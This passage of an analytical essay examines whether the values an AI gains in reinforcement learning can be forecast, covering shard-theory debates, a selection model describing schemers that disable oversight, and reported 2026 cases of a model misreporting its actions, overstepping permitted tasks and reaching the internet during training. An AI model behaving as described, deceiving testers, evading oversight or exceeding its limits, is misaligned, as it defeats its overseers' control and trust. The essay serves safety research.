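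One commenter proposed developing such a theory through large-scale experiments. Designers would train a million AIs with different reward functions, measure how close each came to valuing diamonds, and repeat the process using what they had learned. For practice, they could also try to instil a liking for bananas or chairs. But the commenter noted that a system aware of its training may act differently when tested, so the agents that seemed to improve might only be better at deceiving the designers.

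### From small models to large ones

Turner thinks experiments on existing models can inform predictions about the early training of larger ones, because the late training of a small model should resemble the early training of a larger one. His evidence includes a study of image classifiers in which networks of different designs learned examples in much the same order. Stronger networks first learned the examples that weaker ones had learned, then went on to others. The researchers found no real dataset on which the order differed between networks, though they could construct artificial ones. But the study concerned the order in which networks learn right answers. Values depend more on which rule a network adopts when several fit the training data, and McCoy and colleagues' BERT models differed in the rules they adopted.

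The plan also relies on path dependence, because early training on diamonds has to affect everything the agent learns later. A commenter on the plan argued that this effect might vanish as networks grow. Each update changes a very large network's weights only slightly, so the combined effect of many updates is close to the sum of their separate effects, which is the same in any order. The commenter also doubted that gradient descent would build on a successful shard at the expense of others, since each update strengthens everything that would have contributed to the right action. But larger networks usually train on more data, which might restore path dependence.

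If the commenter is right, designers of large systems could predict values from the training data as a whole but could do less to shape them by changing the order of training. There is little evidence for or against this, apart from the greater variation between runs in the larger of the two BERT models.

### What the critics doubt

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute responded in *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* (2022) that he doubted the plan would produce general intelligence. He argued that training only on diamond-related tasks would produce an unintelligent robot that steers towards diamonds. If designers add tasks that require thinking, he argued, the rewards will also strengthen goals unrelated to diamonds, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently.

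Turner replied that his curriculum did include tasks that require thinking, and that he expected other shards to form. He also described how RL might make a robot more capable than the people it had imitated. Simple formulas often make better judgements than experts, perhaps because experts know which facts matter but weigh them badly. RL might similarly find better ways to combine skills that the network had already learned by imitation. This is a plausible account of how abilities could grow, but the problem of side goals remains, because a forecaster would also have to predict the strength of all those other shards.

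Soares also expected any goal related to diamonds to break up into subgoals about glittering things, stones cut in certain styles, or being close to diamonds. Turner asked why these would replace a concern for diamonds instead of existing alongside it. Turner agreed that the diamond-shard might not form properly and called this one of the main ways he expected the plan to fail, but thought simple changes to training would probably fix it. The maze-solving mouse partly supports both views. It learned to seek the corner as well as the cheese, and spreading the cheese more widely in training reduced the fault.

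Soares and Turner also disagreed about the purpose of the exercise. MIRI had posed the diamond problem to find out how to aim a mind at a chosen target in general, and Soares thought that training a robot to make some diamonds would not show how to do that. Turner compared his proposal to advising someone to solve computer vision with deep learning, which is good advice even if the adviser can't say how the trained network will work inside.

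In *Failure modes in a shard theory alignment plan*, Thomas Kwa objected to a plan to instil corrigibility, a willingness to let people modify the system. The plan assumes that researchers can find the map from reward schedules to behaviour, that they can invert it, and that it will carry over to stronger models. Kwa argued that nobody had shown these assumptions to be true, though he did not claim that any of them was false. He also argued that meeting all three might be no easier than solving the alignment problem as others describe it.

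Kwa thought that the analogy with people, which gives the programme much of its appeal, breaks down once tendencies turn into considered values. For example, his own concern for animals came partly from the culture around him and partly from abstract reasoning about how animal and human suffering are alike. He also gave up animal products for a month, and decided that he had better moral intuitions once he no longer associated animals with food. Someone with a full record of his past rewards might not have predicted this, and Kwa doubted that bargaining between shards could explain it. He therefore added the requirement that predictable kinds of value formation, such as bargaining, happen before unpredictable ones, such as philosophical reflection.

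A corrigible system might also be useless. If some of its shards look for effective plans and others reject any plan that works against people, the share of its plans that are acceptable might shrink as the system becomes more powerful.

Turner's brief reply was mostly about Kwa's comparison with other approaches. He thought the usual approach, which splits the problem into finding a good objective and getting a system to pursue it, was far harder than the shard approach because it goes against the way minds tend to learn. Kwa then claimed only that the shard approach isn't clearly much easier, if the usual split makes sense. Neither offered a way to find the map.

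### When a system reflects on its own values

Soares thought the plan would fail when the agent became intelligent enough to examine itself, because what its shards turn into depends heavily on how it resolves conflicts between them. Most people probably couldn't bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand others one at a time, but people can drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who noticed this inconsistency might decide to care more about distant strangers, or to care less about people nearby. The strongest feeling also doesn't always decide the outcome. A person who greatly enjoys mocking a rival group but feels slightly uneasy about it may, on reflection, side with the unease.

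Turner answered that an agent mainly motivated by diamonds would reject any new set of values that it expected to yield fewer diamonds. He thought the mocking example showed one specific way a shard can disappear, through direct conflict with other powerful shards. Shards that merely compete for resources could trade. An agent with shards for diamonds and for staples might use one kind of comet for diamonds and another for staples.

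His answer assumes that the diamond-shard still guides most of the agent's choices while the agent reflects. Chan's toy rule, in which the agent follows each shard with a probability that grows with its score in the current context, shows how this assumption could fail. Suppose, using invented scores, that the diamond-shard scores 4 and the power-shard 2 in mazes, so the diamond-shard guides 88% of choices. If the scores are reversed when the agent thinks about its own values, the diamond-shard guides only 12% of the choices that matter most. A forecast based on the agent's behavior in mazes would not predict this reversal.

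Commenters on Soares's post disagreed about which case is more likely. One treated reflection as a context like any other, so designers could have the agent reflect during training and reward it for concluding that it wants more diamonds. It is unclear how far training in mazes activates the diamond-shard during reflection. Researchers could measure an early version of this by training a language model on one kind of task and then asking it to revise its own priorities. Another commenter expected shards tied to planning, such as ones for science or for power, to have a built-in advantage, and compared weaker shards to the urge to eat ice cream, which a person plans around without considering ice cream important.

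*Thomas Larsen's Shortform* summarised the shard theorists' view as saying that an agent will protect its values, because an agent that wants paperclips can see that losing this desire would mean fewer paperclips. Larsen offered nihilism as a counter-example, since many philosophically inclined teenagers go through a nihilist phase, though he added that it quickly ends.

More recently, a forum participant accepted shard theory for current language models, but argued that greater intelligence and reflection will by default produce systems that maximise one goal or pursue reward itself, a possibility shard theory doesn't rule out. Rules learned from today's models would then no longer hold.

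Turner's account also ends with an agent whose shards have merged into one consistent policy. The disagreement is therefore more about whether anyone can predict what capable systems will coherently pursue than about whether they become coherent.

Humans are the only example of minds whose abilities grew greatly after selection had shaped their motives, and commenters on Soares's post drew opposite conclusions from it. One pointed out that people still have children, although evolution gave them many separate drives instead of a single desire to spread their genes. Another answered that people with more education and income tend to have fewer children, and that contraception has separated sex from reproduction. Both descriptions are accurate. An observer 50,000 years ago could have predicted that people would keep wanting sex and caring for children, but would have needed to foresee contraception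 to predict the birth rate.

### Predicting motives by selection

In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed a different way to forecast motives, called the behavioral selection model. A forecaster asks which motives would have led a system to act in ways that training rewards, without following training step by step. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up, restates this in terms of cognitive patterns, meaning whatever inside a system drives some of its behavior. A pattern has influence after training only if training keeps it, so the patterns most likely to remain are those that led the system to act in ways that best ensured training would keep them.

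Three kinds of pattern fit this description. A fitness-seeker wants reward, or influence after training, for its own sake. A schemer wants that influence to achieve some other long-term goal. A kludge is a collection of narrower aims that happened to earn reward, such as making tests pass or pleasing the user. All three would cheat on a badly written test if cheating scored well, but they would act differently from one another after release.

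| Motive | In training | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | Does whatever scores best | Pursues high scores by new means as they become available, possibly including manipulation |
| Schemer | Does whatever scores best | Tries to gain power, for example by disabling oversight or influencing the training of later models |
| Kludge | Does whatever scores best | Keeps its old habits, and is unlikely to carry out competent plans unlike anything in training |

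The model therefore makes a strong prediction about conduct in training and leaves the motive open. A simple calculation, which is not Mallen and Shlegeris's own, shows why. Suppose each update favours one motive over another by a small factor s. After T updates the odds between them are

odds_new = odds_old × e^(sT)

With s = 0.01 and 1,000 updates, the odds change by a factor of about 22,000, so even a slight advantage in score is decisive. If the two motives score equally, s is zero and the odds do not change. A forecaster then has to know which motives were likely to begin with, and selection provides no information about that. Theories of training might. Under singular learning theory, the likelier motive would be the one that is simpler for the network to represent, while Turner would expect the one the agent acquired first.

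Training may also favour several values equally in a weaker system but only one of them in a more capable system. Chan reasoned in 2022 that as an AI is trained on more kinds of task, fewer narrow aims would match the reward in all of them, so training should increasingly favour direct pursuit of reward. Turner expects only a weak desire for reward, because an agent forms other values before it starts to understand its training. Experiments that widen the range of tasks while keeping the model fixed could help to decide between these predictions.

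The follow-up calls the model quite predictive in the short to medium term but acknowledges that it has a major gap because it leaves out reflection, which might be the main cause of AI motives. The follow-up also compares AI systems to people, whose motives depend heavily on culture as well as natural selection. AI systems with better memory and better communication with one another may likewise keep acquiring motives after release. In that case, even a perfect forecast of a system's values at the end of training would cover only the start of its deployment.

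### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Rai reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026) that in some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and that it went beyond its permitted tasks without checking first. It did worse in both respects than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it was less likely than GPT-6 Astra to stop before finishing a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it is difficult to train a model to push through obstacles while staying within its permitted scope.

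OpenAI learned all this by testing a model it had already trained. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the next steps were to investigate the root cause and do further RL on the same base model, rewarding the correct behaviour. This trial and error worked here in the sense that OpenAI found the fault before release.

Jain's remark suggests one possible explanation, that rewards for finishing tasks strengthened a general tendency to keep going, even past limits users had set. OpenAI has not established this. Even if it is correct, the tests would not show whether a model overstepped its limits out of habitual persistence or because it had learned to seek high scores, and the two would need different remedies.

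### What a forecast would add to a safety case

On the day it shelved the model, OpenAI also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes that developers have structured safety documentation before continuing any RL run on a frontier model. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about the risks, of the kind other safety-critical industries use. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings complexity that makes such arguments harder to construct than in aviation or nuclear power.

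The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises the guidelines, which say developers should clean their training data, avoid rewarding cheating, track whether models recognise when they are being tested, and set thresholds that block a run. Developers should also strengthen the isolated environments in which models train and monitor agents with systems that can pause a run automatically. These measures prevent, contain or detect bad conduct, but none predicts the values a run will produce.

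OpenAI had by then halted RL on its most capable models because one of them had reached the internet through a security gap. It resumed on 1 October after tightening its controls and barring internet access during training, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It added that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it depends heavily on isolating models during training.

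No one seems to have published a forecast, made before a large RL run, of the values the run would produce. With such a forecast, a developer could change the rewards before paying for the run. Suppose a model oversteps its permissions in 4% of 1,000 test tasks, and its developer plans an RL run that rewards finishing long tasks (the figures are invented). In its safety case, the developer might forecast with 80% confidence that the rate will be between 3% and 7% at the end of the run, and commit to stopping if it passes 8%. If the rate were 12% a quarter of the way through, the developer would stop the run and learn that the reasoning behind the forecast was wrong while there was still time to find out why.

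The forecast would have to be more accurate than simply assuming that the new model will behave like the last one. That assumption failed for GPT-6.1 Astra, so a useful forecaster has to anticipate when a model will behave worse than its predecessor. The forecast would also have to cover the situations the system will meet after release, where motives matter most, including situations that no test reproduces.

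Developers carry out few runs on this scale, so it would take a long time to build up a forecaster's record. A forecaster who is right 70% of the time has a 17% chance of getting five forecasts in a row right, compared with 59% for one who is right 90% of the time. Five successes would therefore be only modest evidence that a forecaster is as reliable as Turner's later steps require. Developers could collect many more results from small runs, but they would also need to test how well small runs predict large ones.
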